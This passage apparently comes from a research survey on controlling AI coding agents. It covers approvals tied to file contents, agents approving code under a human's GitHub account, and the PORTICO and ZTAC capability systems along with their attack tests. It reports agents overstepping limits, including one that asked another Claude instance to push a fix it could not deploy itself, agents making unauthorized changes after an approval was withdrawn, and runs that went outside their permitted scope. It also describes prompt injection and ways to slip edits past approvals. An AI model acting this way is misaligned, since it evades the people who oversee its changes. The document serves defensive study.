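After September 28, 259 of the 360 approvals that counted came from engineers' accounts. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, so Manji could not check whether agents had submitted those approvals too. Instead, Manji asked the two engineers, called E1 and E2 in the paper, how they worked.

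On a five-point scale for "I've read and understood every changed line", E1 chose 3 and E2 chose 4. E1 had review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checked their findings, read the draft that would appear under E1's name and decided whether to post it. So E1's approvals also relied partly on agents, but they came with a stated human decision, which the lead's approvals lack.

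The engineers were often unsure whether a colleague or an agent had prepared the change they were reviewing. When asked whether they knew, E1 gave a rating of 2 and E2 a rating of 3. E1 said that knowing made no difference to the review.

Both found review most useful when they tested a change against something outside the changed code, such as real data or boundary values. The automated run had passed for one agent-built change, but E1 ran it five times and saw a test fail three times. The team fixed the problem before merging. E1 thought review added little when it only confirmed what the automated tests had already shown.

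E1, a human reviewer, also approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that somebody correct a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were soon merged into the main branch through the lead account without the correction. A formal request for changes might have blocked them. This failure did not depend on agents approving anything, because E1 had written the condition where GitHub's rule could not take it into account.

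Two engineers are too few to represent reviewers in general. They were also answering their own manager, with little anonymity, so they may have softened any criticism. E1's examples are more reliable than the ratings because Manji could trace them in GitHub's records. But someone who mainly checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed, and neither engineer could easily have noticed if this had happened.

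### Separate identities, and approvals only people can give

Manji recommends giving each agent role its own identity on GitHub. The usual way is to use a GitHub App, a registered program with its own name and permissions. According to GitHub, an app doesn't need a paid seat, can be limited to selected repositories and uses tokens that expire quickly. A team of three would mainly need time to set up the apps and change the scripts that rely on the lead's login.

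A new identity helps only if the agents can no longer use the old one. An agent session on the lead's computer could still find the lead's saved GitHub credentials and use them to approve changes. The lead would have to run the agents somewhere without those credentials, such as a separate virtual machine. Anthropic already has its developers code on remote virtual machines, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. A small company can do this too, but somebody has to maintain the machines, and the agents lose convenient access to the lead's files and tools.

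The team would also need to stop the new identities from approving changes. On GitHub, the permission that lets an app open pull requests also lets it review them. Manji therefore suggests a CODEOWNERS file, which lists the people responsible for each part of a repository, and a rule requiring one of them to approve. Agents could still comment, but their approvals would not satisfy the rule.

GitHub's *About code owners* explains that one listed owner's approval is enough, and that GitHub reads the list from the branch receiving the change. A pull request therefore cannot add an agent to the list and then count that agent's approval. But the CODEOWNERS file needs an owner too, or a later change could add an agent without an owner's approval. Private repositories need a paid plan to use code owners. The same plans cover branch protection, which Bashi already used, so the company would probably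 pay nothing extra.

Separate identities would create one new gap. GitHub now records the lead as the author of every pull request the lead's sessions open, so an engineer has to approve it. If the sessions had their own identity, the lead could ask for a change and then be the only person to approve it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a rule against this for Copilot, but Bashi would need its own arrangement for other agents. The team could simply agree that an engineer always reviews the work of the lead's agents, but that alone would be another unenforced instruction.

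The larger drawback is the demand on the lead's time. Since September 28, sessions had submitted about six approvals per working day on the engineers' pull requests. If approvals are reserved for people, the lead has to make those decisions or pass them to the other engineer. Each engineer already gave a median of 6.5 approvals on days when they approved anything. They could perhaps handle more, but they would probably read less closely or rely more on review agents.

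Repeat approvals add to the load. Manji found that after September 28, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the pull request had changed. In 29 of those cases, the change only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. E1 described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort", which also means that it adds very little checking. GitHub's merge queue can test pending changes together without requiring each author to update a branch first. At release, GitHub offered the feature to organizations with public repositories and to Enterprise Cloud customers, so a small company with a private repository may have to pay for a more expensive plan.

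### Keeping agents away from the settings

Under Manji's proposal, agents could still open, push and merge pull requests, but only people could change branch protection. This would have prevented the suspensions in September and early October, or at least required a person to make each one. Of the proposed changes, it probably offers the most protection for the least effort, because a company rarely needs to alter these settings, so the lead would have little extra work in an ordinary week.

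If only the lead is an administrator, an urgent fix may have to wait until the lead is awake. A second administrator solves that problem but gives another person the power to suspend the rule. Bashi could accept this and log every change to the settings with a reason, as Manji also recommends. An agent that can write to the log could record a false reason, so the team should keep the log where agents cannot edit it.

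Protecting the branches used for stacks as well would have stopped six of the seven quick merges, but the engineer would have had to approve each intermediate version again. That seems excessive when somebody reviews the combined change before it reaches the main branch. It would take less work to record that the orchestrator made the intermediate merges and to state that only the final approval counts as evidence.

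Narrow permissions can also fail when an agent can ask other agents for help. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that could investigate production problems but not deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude instance over Slack to push a fix. Human review caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to account for which other agents it can reach and what those agents can do.

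Anthropic uses separate identities but does not require a person to approve every change. It still requires human approval for critical code, logs the reasons for each automated approval and has people review a sample weighted toward riskier changes. Clinton also reports that the software company Intercom approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. These figures come from an article that promotes Anthropic's tools. Anthropic also has a security team to run the logging and sampling.

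A three-person company could still adopt a simpler version, letting an agent approve documentation fixes under the agent's own name and requiring a person to approve changes to payments or customer data. GitHub now lets administrators count Copilot's approvals toward the required number, and these at least appear as Copilot's. The lead would have fewer changes to read, and an auditor could see which changes a model had approved and judge whether that was acceptable.

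Three days after the study ended, Bashi had not adopted any of these identity or approval changes. The agents still acted through the lead account, and the branches used for stacks were still unprotected. Before the auditor tests the company's controls, Manji plans to give the agents their own identity and require a person's approval.

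## Approvals that stay valid after the files behind them change

On Bashi's main branch, an approval counted only if it named the exact commit that GitHub merged. Many other approvals cover much less. A reviewer may approve a single deployment file, or a developer may give a coding agent *standing approval* for a command, which lets the agent run it later without asking again. Other files can determine what the approved file or command does, and the approval stays valid even if another process edits them.

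### The approved file and the files it loads

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) describes a workflow file, `deploy.yml`, that contains little more than the command to run Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from descriptions in text files. The permissions that the deployment grants are in another file, which Terraform loads from the directory `terraform/modules/iam`.

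Suppose a reviewer reads `deploy.yml` and approves it. The approval system stores the file's path and its *digest*, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file's contents change. Before the deployment starts, another process edits a separate permissions file so that the deployed program can write to a storage area. A checker recalculates the digest of `deploy.yml`, gets the same result and accepts the approval. The workflow then uses its cloud credentials to grant a permission that the reviewer never saw.

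Whoever made the edit needed write access to one file but no right to deploy. If they could not have deployed the change alone, the workflow is a confused deputy under Rajani and colleagues' definition. The reviewer's approval doesn't count as an endorsement of the edit, because the reviewer endorsed `deploy.yml` as it worked with the old permissions. The edit could also be accidental, for example if an automated job regenerated the file or another agent session was still working on it.

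Hossen tested the problem on local copies of files from two public repositories. In one, an edit outside the approved workflow gave a deployed role write access to storage. In the other, a one-line edit to a settings file lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. Both times, a check of the approved file alone passed, while a check of all the relevant files failed. The tests show that the gap exists in ordinary project layouts, but not that anyone has exploited it in those projects.

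### What current approvals cover

On GitHub, a project can require a reviewer's approval before a workflow job deploys to a protected environment, such as production. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the job also cannot read that environment's secrets, such as credentials, until a reviewer approves it.

If an approved job uses the commit that started the workflow, later edits to the branch don't affect it. But some jobs fetch a branch by name after the approval and run whatever it contains at that point. GitHub warns that somebody could submit harmless code for review and change it afterwards, and recommends that such jobs fetch a fixed commit.

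Standing approvals in coding agents are looser. According to Anthropic, the command approvals that Claude Code saves and shares between worktrees match only the text of a command. For example, the rule `npm test *` covers any command that starts with `npm test`. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex compares a command's arguments with a saved prefix. Neither kind of rule records file contents.

The same command can do different things at different times. `npm run build`, for instance, runs whatever build script the project currently defines. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove that an approval policy cannot reliably allow one run and refuse another if the two look identical to it. The policy needs more information, such as the contents of the script.

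*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 flaws that vendors had fixed in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed valid after something it depended on, such as a script or a policy, changed. In the other 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. Thirteen of the 17 flaws concerned OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attacker had installed on users' machines, so the sample is weak evidence of how common such flaws are in other products.

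One of the five was in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) records that once a user had approved a tool configuration, Cursor kept trusting it even after its contents changed. Version 1.3 fixed this.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-32979* (2026) describes a separate flaw in OpenClaw, which could run an approved command after its script had been rewritten if it had been unable to tie the approval to exactly one local file. Hossen reports that OpenClaw now refuses such a command unless it can tie the approval to one script. This improves on matching text, but the script may still load other files.

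### Four ways to tie an approval to content

Hossen defines the *authority set* of a run as every repository file that the run is configured to read. This includes the approved file, the files it loads, the files those load, and so on. A run may read only some of these files.

A *binding* is the part of an approval record that ties the approval to the contents of a set of files, *S*. It is *sound* if *S* includes every file in the authority set *A* (*S* ⊇ *A*), so that no change to those files can go unnoticed. It is *exact* if *S* contains those files and no others (*S* = *A*), so that unrelated changes don't trigger a new request.

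| Binding | What the record stores | When it is sound | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file | The path and digest of that file | The run reads no other repository file | The same condition |
| Authority set | A list of files and one digest calculated over all of them | The list includes every file in the authority set | The list contains only those files |
| Manifest | The digest of a manifest, which is a file that lists other files and their digests | The manifest includes every file in the authority set, and the checker verifies each one | The manifest contains only those files |
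| Whole commit | The commit's identifier | Always, if the run uses that commit | The run reads every file in the repository |

If the Terraform deployment reads `deploy.yml`, `terraform/main.tf` and the permissions file, a binding that covers only the first two is unsound, because the approval would stay valid after the permissions file changed. A binding that covers all three and the project's README is sound but not exact, because correcting a typo in the README would end the approval.

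A list of three files can also become incomplete. Terraform loads every configuration file in a directory, so somebody could add a fourth file to `terraform/modules/iam` without changing the other three. Hossen therefore requires a binding to cover the names and digests of all files in any directory that a tool loads in full, so that adding a file changes the directory's digest.

Even a sound binding works only if the run uses the content the checker examined. In a shared checkout, another session could edit the permissions file between the check and the deployment. To prevent this, the system must run from a protected copy of the files it just verified. Capability systems for coding agents similarly tie approval of a commit to the content of Git's index.

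### How often the other files change

The gap would matter little if the files behind an approval rarely changed on their own. To find out how often they do, Hossen searched GitHub for files that depend on other files for part of what they do, and built a set of 20 cases from 20 public repositories. Most of the cases were workflows, and a few were policy programs or other configuration. Their authority sets ranged from 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5.

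Hossen then examined up to 500 past commits in each repository, 5,251 in total. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. The approved file itself changed in 246 of the 542. The other 296 (54.6%) changed only other files in the set, so a check of the approved file alone would have missed them. Hossen found no attacks among these changes, which were ordinary development.

The same counts show how often each binding would end a standing approval.

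| Binding | Commits that end the approval | Share of all 5,251 commits | Relevant changes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command text only | 0 | 0% | 542 |
| One file | 246 | 4.7% | 296 |
| Authority set, or a manifest of the same files | 542 | 10.3% | 0 |
| Whole commit | 5,251 | 100% | 0 |

Over 100 typical commits, a one-file binding would invalidate the approval about five times, an authority-set binding about ten times and a commit binding every time. The authority-set binding's five or so additional invalidations come from changes that the one-file binding misses. The person may get fewer approval requests than this, because a new approval is needed only when the command next runs. If four relevant commits arrive between two deployments, one new approval can cover all four.

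The 54.6% figure is much less certain than you would expect from the counts, because projects differ widely. Hossen resampled the 20 repositories and got a 95% interval of 35.6% to 70.6%. Three repositories accounted for 203 of the 296 missed changes, and one of them accounted for 130. Without that repository, the share falls to 166 of 381, or 43.6%. Five repositories had no missed changes.

A one-file check misses a much larger share of relevant changes for some types of file than for others. When a project used a program to generate its workflows, the two nearly always changed together, and the check missed only 1 of 24 relevant changes. For deployments that depended on separate settings and infrastructure files, it missed 145 of 184.

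Hossen also chose cases in which the approved file depended on others, so the results don't describe repositories in general. The study applied each project's latest list of files to its whole history, although past runs may have read different files. The results suggest that changes of this kind are common in projects that split up their deployment files, but they don't establish a precise rate.

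The finding also applies to rules about who must review a file, such as those in the CODEOWNERS file that Manji's proposal for Bashi relied on. If a team assigns an owner to `deploy.yml` but not to the files it loads, someone can change the deployed permissions through those files without that owner's approval. In Hossen's sample, a rule covering only the approved file would have missed the same 296 commits.

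### Asking the agent for the list

Someone has to identify the authority set before a system can bind it. The coding agent is an obvious choice, since it has usually read the repository and already writes the description that the user approves. In June 2026, Hossen tested Codex CLI and Claude Code in this role. Codex ran on GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, and Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models or different settings could give better results.

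The test used four cases: a Terraform deployment, a software installation with Helm, a policy decision, and a control that needed only one file. Each agent did each case eight times with every record format. In one format, the agent could record a digest covering as many files as it thought the approval needed. Hossen had checked by hand which files each approval needed, and worked out from each digest which files the agent had included.

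Hossen excluded two Codex runs that had read a folder containing an earlier answer, which left 62 records. Of these, 59 covered every file in the audited set. Within those 59, 24 matched the set exactly and 35 included extra files, which is safe but leads to unnecessary requests.

The number of exact records depends on how one treats Helm. In all 16 Helm runs, the agents included the whole directory that Helm loads, 62 files instead of the 43 that Hossen had judged relevant. If including the whole directory counts as correct, which is reasonable because Helm does open it, 40 of the 62 records were exact.

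The Terraform case was the least consistent, with five different lists in 16 runs. Codex chose the 43 audited files every time. Claude Code's eight runs produced the other four lists:

- three runs included the entire workspace;
- two included the workflow and everything in the Terraform directory;
- two included five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files;
- one included every repository file but wrote the paths in the wrong format, so a checker would have rejected the record.

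The two records without any Terraform files are the dangerous ones, because a checker that relied on them would have accepted any change to the permissions in the deployment. In both runs, Claude Code mentioned in its summary that the workflow used Terraform. The test was somewhat unfair, because the workspace lacked the file that connected the workflow to the Terraform directory. But Codex had the same workspace and included the Terraform files every time.

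### Why the checker needs its own list

The agents calculated the digest correctly in 61 of the 62 records. A correct digest shows only that the listed files have not changed, not that the list is complete, so the two records that left out Terraform looked as valid as the others. If an agent also listed the file names, the checker could verify the calculation but still could not identify any missing files.

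Hossen also gave the agents a way to warn that a one-file record was too small. They gave this warning in 44 of 48 runs where the task needed several files, but also in 15 of 16 control runs where one file was enough. A checker therefore could not use the warning to decide which approvals need a longer list.

Letting the agent write the list also creates a security risk, because the agent then helps decide what its own approval covers. Prompt injection could lead it to leave out the file that an attacker plans to edit. None of Hossen's runs involved an attacker, so the 59 successes don't show how the agents would do against one.

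Hossen recommends that the checker calculate the digest itself and take the list from a source it can verify. One such source is the deployment tool. Terraform can save a plan of the changes it would make, and HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* says the plan file contains a full copy of the configuration. A person can review the plan, and Terraform can then apply it without reading the configuration again. This would have kept the edit in the opening example from taking effect.

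Saved plans are less convenient than a single command because the system has to apply the plan on the same kind of machine that created it, with the same plugin versions, and protect the plan file, which can contain passwords. The plan covers only Terraform's part of the deployment, so the workflow that starts Terraform needs a separate check.

HashiCorp, which develops Terraform, also warns about previews in its hosted service, HCP Terraform. Some previews are for information only, and the service recalculates the changes when the user starts the real run. If the configuration has changed in the meantime, the service may apply changes that nobody reviewed. HCP Terraform also offers saved plans, and HashiCorp says the service discards them automatically if another run changes the infrastructure first.

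Another source is a manifest that the project keeps in its repository and reviews like any other file. This works with any tool, but somebody has to update the manifest whenever the deployment starts reading a new file. Listing the files correctly is hard for people too. Hossen started with 30 draft lists, produced by a script and manual work. After a careful audit, Hossen kept 8 unchanged, corrected 12 and dropped 10, including 7 that proved impossible to complete.

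The simplest source is a directory rule, which covers everything in the folders that a deployment uses. It needs little upkeep and covers new files, but irrelevant edits in those folders also trigger a request for approval. In two of Hossen's three multi-file test cases, one relevant file was outside the main directories, so the rule would miss it unless it was listed separately.

The agent's list is still useful for comparison. If the agent lists a file that the manifest leaves out, a person can check whether the manifest is out of date.

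### What a matching digest cannot show

A sound binding shows that the files have not changed since a person approved them, but like the approval records at Bashi, it does not show that the person read them. The largest authority set in Hossen's sample had 44 files, and a reviewer might open only the workflow. If another session had slipped an unwanted edit into one of the other 43, the approval would cover that edit too. To avoid this, the system should show the reviewer every change to the set since the last approval.

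The binding also covers only files in the repository. Downloaded packages, other projects' workflow components and the state of the cloud service need their own controls. Cline's altered cache, for example, would have passed all four checks.

An approval can also end while every file stays the same. If a manager approves a deployment, then learns of a problem and withdraws the approval ten minutes later, the file digests still match. Santos-Grueiro therefore argues that the service making the change should check that the approval is still in force and make the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise, somebody could withdraw the approval between the check and the change.

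Santos-Grueiro tested this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, which fixed bugs and published the results. The approval for production disappeared partway through the task. When the release service checked only that the code and target were consistent, the agent, run with three leading models, published all 12 fixes to production without valid approval. When the service also checked the approval, no fixes reached production. In 11 of the 12 runs with this added check, the agent then published to a test environment, which its instructions allowed and for which it had separate approval.

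Agents can respect the withdrawal of an approval if they are told about it. In a wider set of simulated tasks, the approval or something it depended on changed midway. When the agents were not notified, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30. When they were notified, the counts fell to 1 and 0. But an approval can be withdrawn after the agent last looks for notices, so notices cannot replace the final check.

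### The cost of asking again

Tying an approval to a commit is the safest of the four bindings for files in the repository, because nobody has to work out which files matter. It also has few drawbacks for a single deployment that starts soon after the approval. The system runs the approved commit and ignores later changes. Hossen recommends this binding wherever a run can use a fixed commit.

Tying an approval to the current version of the files works poorly for standing approvals, because any later edit, even to documentation, ends the approval. It also works poorly when many agents share a target. Santos-Grueiro simulated 16 workers that each held an approval tied to the current version of the same item. The first write changed the version and invalidated the other 15 approvals, so only 1 in 16 requests succeeded. When each worker had its own item and enough time, all the requests succeeded.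 The simulated workers all acted at once, which exaggerates the problem for most teams, but ten agents merging into one branch would face a milder version of it.

HashiCorp reports the same effect with Terraform plans. Applying one plan invalidates any others that Terraform calculated from the same starting point, so HashiCorp recommends having only one plan awaiting approval at a time. That avoids wasted reviews, but other changes have to wait.

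GitHub can cancel a pull request's approval when the approved changes are altered, as it did at Bashi. Projects can instead keep the old approvals and require approval of the latest version from someone other than the last person to push. GitHub calls this a compromise for pull requests that need many reviews, and says canceling the old approvals is safer if a project is worried about people adding unapproved content.

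For standing approvals, an authority-set binding seems the better compromise because it stays in force through about nine commits in ten on average. The rate again varies widely. In Hossen's sample, 20 of 1,034 commits (about 2%) would have ended an approval for the policy programs, compared with 131 of 277 (47%) for the reusable workflow steps. If approvals end that often, people may start approving requests without reading them.

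Binding an approval to file contents suits some commands much better than others. A developer who lets an agent run `npm test` without asking expects it to edit the code and rerun the tests, perhaps dozens of times. Because the tests read the code, almost every edit would end the approval. For tests, a sandbox that limits what they can access is more practical. Deployment commands run less often and use more powerful credentials, so an extra approval request is easier to justify.

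Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on file contents by predicting what a command would do, such as using the network or writing files, and tying the approval to those predictions. On 17 test workflows, this reduced the number of effects missing from the approval record from 10 to 3. But their policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases, often when the request revealed nothing new. A stricter rule for when to ask would have cut that to 7 of the 18, but would have let through two of the seven cases in which the command alone had not revealed an effect.

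When files no longer match the versions an approval was bound to, the system must either refuse the action or ask for approval again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, separate these two responses in a design for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that an agent can load. If a skill's dependencies have changed for a legitimate reason, their system requires a new approval and leaves the old one unchanged. The record then shows what each person approved and when, but somebody still has to judge whether the change was legitimate.

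## PORTICO and ZTAC: capabilities built for coding agents

An approval tied to exact files protects a project only if a program checks it before the agent acts. Many developers build agents with toolkits that make no comparable check by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three of these toolkits in June 2026: LangChain and LlamaIndex, which are general-purpose libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services.

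### Authorizing a tool and authorizing a call

All three toolkits let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checked whether the agent should make a particular call with the values the model supplied. Suppose a shop gives its support agent a refund tool. The toolkit can confirm that the tool exists and that the amount is a number, but not that the shop owes the customer that amount.

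Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating", a loose use of the word "capability". Strictly, a capability would be closer to permission to refund one particular order.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a simulated merchant. LangChain's standard code executed a scripted model output that redirected the merchant's income to an outsider's account. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the same call because the account was not on the merchant's approved list. This list must never come from the model, since text that leads the model to use a new account could also lead it to approve that account. Tests exposed a bug in ScopeGate's payment limit, and after Mellafe Zuvic corrected it, ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a fixed test set.

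Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report a vulnerability, and a missing default check isn't necessarily one, because developers can add their own checks. LangChain also supplies a component for human review. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, the developer lists certain tools, and a person must approve, edit, reject or respond to each call to them before it runs. The component doesn't pause calls to other tools, so the developer has to know in advance which ones are dangerous. The audit also covered only public code, so Stripe's own servers may make further checks.

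For a coding agent, the same distinction is between permission to run `git push` and permission to push one commit to one branch. But checking the values in a call would still not protect a commit, because `git commit -m "Raise timeout"` contains only a message. If another session had just staged a file, the command would be identical, and the commit would include that file.

Two research systems for coding agents address different parts of this problem. PORTICO limits how long an agent keeps a right, and ZTAC ties each request to the object it will affect.

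### PORTICO: rights that end with a subtask

Coding agents often keep all their rights until a task ends, including any they needed for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools. PORTICO gives the agent a few rights at the start, adds others for particular subtasks and withdraws them when those subtasks end.

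The paper's main example is a task to add an optional timeout setting to a library. The setting starts in `src/api.py`, which has to pass it to `src/serialization.py`. Before the agent begins, somebody writes a *task contract*, a structured file that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, when those later rights end and what it may never use. Here, the agent starts with the API file, its test file and permission to run that test. It may request the serialization file but may never use the project's packaging notes.

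| What happens | PORTICO's response | Files the agent can use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The task starts | Issues the initial rights | The API file and its test |
| The agent tries to read the packaging notes | Refuses | The same |
| The agent requests the serialization file | Finds a matching rule in the contract and grants access | The API and serialization files and their tests |
| The agent reads and edits the serialization file | Allows both | The same |
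| The relevant tests pass | Withdraws the extra access | The API file and its test |
| The agent tries to use the serialization file again | Refuses | The same |

PORTICO grants access by issuing *handles*. Each handle covers one file and one kind of use, such as reading, and works only until that grant ends. The agent cannot create handles, so a handle is a capability in the strict sense. The model may still have the name `src/serialization.py` after PORTICO withdraws access, but the name alone doesn't open the file.

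The model also can't decide when a subtask is over. PORTICO ends a grant when it receives a trusted signal, such as a pass on a test that PORTICO itself started, a change of workflow phase or a decision by an authenticated person. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO logs the statement but doesn't act on it. To regain access to the file later, the agent needs a new grant, which requires a new trusted signal.

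### What withdrawing a right achieves, and what it costs

To isolate the effect of withdrawing rights, Santos-Grueiro built a system identical to PORTICO except that it never withdrew them. Both systems granted the agent the same rights at the same moments. The agent completed all 10 test runs under each. When it tried to read the temporary file again after the subtask ended, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts and the other system allowed all 10.

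The difference follows almost directly from the design, because a system that never withdraws a right will keep allowing its use. The test confirms that PORTICO's withdrawal of rights works and did not stop the agent from finishing these tasks. Santos-Grueiro found the same difference in six cases where a model tried to write files, change Git's data or contact the network after its access had ended. These cases were deliberately chosen, so they don't show how often an agent would misuse an old right in ordinary work.

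In other tests, which ran 37 coding tasks five times each, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of permitted tools. However, about 8% of the runs with the fixed list went outside the task's permitted scope, and none did under PORTICO. When Santos-Grueiro removed the agent's ability to request extra rights, leaving it with only its initial rights, it completed just 21% of the runs.

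The results on real Python projects were mixed. In the main comparison, the agent completed all 14 tasks under every system. In 42 supplementary combinations of task and model, it succeeded in 31 under PORTICO and in all 42 when the system never withdrew a right. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended access too early or offered no way to renew it, and to models that didn't request access again.

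Most of these tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model, and a stronger model might request rights more reliably. In a test on three tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed all three under PORTICO. With unrestricted access, GPT-5.5 also completed all three but went outside the permitted scope in two.

Santos-Grueiro also expected the model to make fewer forbidden attempts if it could see only the actions currently open to it, but the evidence for this is weak. Showing the model a wider range of actions raised the number of refused attempts from 67 to 84 on four tasks but lowered it from 48 to 39 on eight others. PORTICO refused the forbidden attempts either way, so checking each action matters more than hiding the options.

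### The contract and the catalog

PORTICO needs a correct contract because it enforces a bad one just as strictly. When Santos-Grueiro changed the timeout contract to allow access to a forbidden note, PORTICO permitted the access. Removing the rule for the serialization file stopped the agent from doing work that needed that file.

Writing a contract is like listing an authority set, except that it has to be done before the work begins. This is a serious problem for coding, because a developer who asks an agent to find a bug often doesn't know which files are involved. Templates may help, since eight of them covered all 70 tasks in one collection, but Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long people took to write or review a contract.

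PORTICO also needs a catalog that correctly lists what each tool call will read, change or contact. This is fairly easy for a tool that reads one file, but a shell command can do almost anything. If PORTICO can't classify a command, it refuses it or requires explicit approval. Every action must also go through PORTICO, because a handle can't restrict a program that opens files by another route.

Even with a perfect contract and catalog, PORTICO would not track who wrote a file's contents. If another session had left an unfinished edit in `src/serialization.py`, an agent with valid handles could build on it and save both sets of changes together.

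### ZTAC: finding the object behind a name

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, observes that many security checks approve a name, such as a file path or a command, while the effect depends on the object the name refers to. For example, a file called `config.txt` may be a link to `.env`, where the project keeps its passwords. A check based only on the name will treat a request for the file as harmless.

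Commey's Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC) runs the agent in a *cell*, a sandbox that prevents it from opening project files, starting programs or using the network directly. The agent has to send each request to a separate program, the *broker*. The broker finds the object the request actually refers to, applies the project's policy to it, asks a reviewer for approval if the policy requires it, and checks that it still has the same object when it carries out the request. If the agent asks for `config.txt` in the example above, the reviewer sees a request to read `.env`.

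The broker may also have to start a program for the agent, such as a Python script. It runs the program in another sandbox with rules generated from the same policy, so that the program cannot do what the broker would refuse to do directly.

ZTAC's approvals work much like single-use capabilities. Each approval lets one agent perform one operation on one object, and the agent cannot transfer it to another agent or use it for another file. ZTAC is not a pure capability system, however, because the agent still sends names and the broker consults a policy.

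### Commits tied to the index

The broker lets an agent stage changes without approval, but a person has to approve each commit. The commit must use the index as it stands, so the broker refuses `git commit -a` and any commit command that names files. These forms take content from the working tree, which may have changed since the review. This prevents the mistake in Kumar's project, where naming a file in the commit command brought in other agents' unstaged edits.

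The broker also ties the approval to the state of the repository, including the index, the current branch and the current revision (the commit that the new one will build on). When the agent presents the approval, the broker checks the repository again. If the index or the current revision has changed, the agent has to request a new approval. Each approval works only once and expires after ten minutes.

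Suppose the agent in the `orders.py` example stages its new timeout and asks to commit it. A reviewer inspects and approves the staged change. Another process then stages the reworded error message in the same file. The index has changed, so the broker rejects the approval, and the error message stays out of the commit. If the other process had only saved its edit to disk, the approval would still be valid, but the commit would leave out that edit because Git commits only what is in the index.

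Commey added this protection after finding that an early version of ZTAC tied an approval only to the text of the request. An agent could get a commit approved, stage another file and then include that file in the approved commit. This was one of eight flaws Commey found and fixed in the prototype. Seven of them involved the same confusion between names and objects that ZTAC was meant to prevent.

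The protection covers changes that arrive after the review, but not earlier ones. If the other process saves its error message before the agent runs `git add orders.py`, the index will contain both edits when the reviewer sees the request, and the approval will cover both. The broker's summary of a command lists its arguments and working directory, so the reviewer would apparently have to inspect the staged lines separately.

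A very short gap also remains between the broker's last check and the commit. Programs that the broker starts cannot use this gap, because the broker handles one request at a time and those programs have already stopped. The developer's editor runs outside ZTAC, so it could use the gap.

Approvals for other Git commands are weaker. For a merge, the broker records the state of the current branch but does not reliably record the revision the agent is merging into it. The branch being merged could therefore change after the approval. Commey says ZTAC would have to tie approvals to those revisions too to offer the same guarantee for merges.

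The prototype also blocks Git from using the network, so an agent can commit but can't push with Git. A team using ZTAC would need another way to send the commit to the server, with its own check that the pushed revision was the approved one.

### Test results and failed workflows

Commey tested ZTAC against 74 scripted attacks and compared it with two simpler systems. One used a list of permitted tools and commands. The other added a sandbox for commands, modeled on those in current coding agents.

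| | Tool allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 66 | 56 | 2 |
| Attacks held for a reviewer | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Attacks blocked | 8 | 18 | 58 |
| Ordinary operations completed, out of 46 | 46 | 46 | 43 |
| Approval prompts during those operations | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Complete workflows finished, out of 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC disclosed a secret through a destination the policy allowed. Commey included them to show the system's limits.

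The 14 held attacks are harder to count as successes for ZTAC, because each would have gone ahead if a reviewer had approved it. When Commey removed the approval rules, 18 more attacks succeeded, a bigger increase than removing any other defense caused. ZTAC therefore depends heavily on its reviewers, and Commey didn't test how well people would make these decisions. In the test of ordinary operations, a simulated reviewer approved everything.

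ZTAC failed to finish three of the seven workflows:

- creating a virtual environment, which is a separate set of Python packages for one project;
- running a build that started another program;
- editing a file and committing it with `git commit -a`.

The agent can easily avoid the last failure by staging the file explicitly and then committing it, which worked in Commey's tests. The other two are more serious. ZTAC stops the programs it runs from starting further programs, since a leftover program could change files between a later check and the action that check was supposed to protect. But build tools routinely start other programs. Commey calls the ban "blunt" and suggests that a Linux feature for managing groups of processes could allow a looser rule, provided that every program in the group ended with the request.

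ZTAC also protects the files that define a virtual environment. A code editor may later run that environment's Python program outside the sandbox, so an agent that can change those files may be able to run code with the developer's full rights. However, the protection blocks a routine step in many Python projects.

Among the individual operations, a Python script's attempt to read a file of environment settings also failed. The script's sandbox refuses such reads because a running script, unlike an agent that requests the file directly, cannot wait for a person's approval.

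ZTAC adds little delay. A request that does no work takes 4.0 milliseconds, and the programs Commey measured took between 8.5 and 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC than without it. A user would hardly notice this next to the time a model takes to choose its next action. Waiting for a reviewer would take much longer, and ZTAC asked for approval about once every six operations. Commey suggests that a team could allow commits on a scratch branch without approval. That would mean fewer prompts, but those commits would no longer be tied to content that a person had reviewed.

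### Whether Hardy's argument carries over

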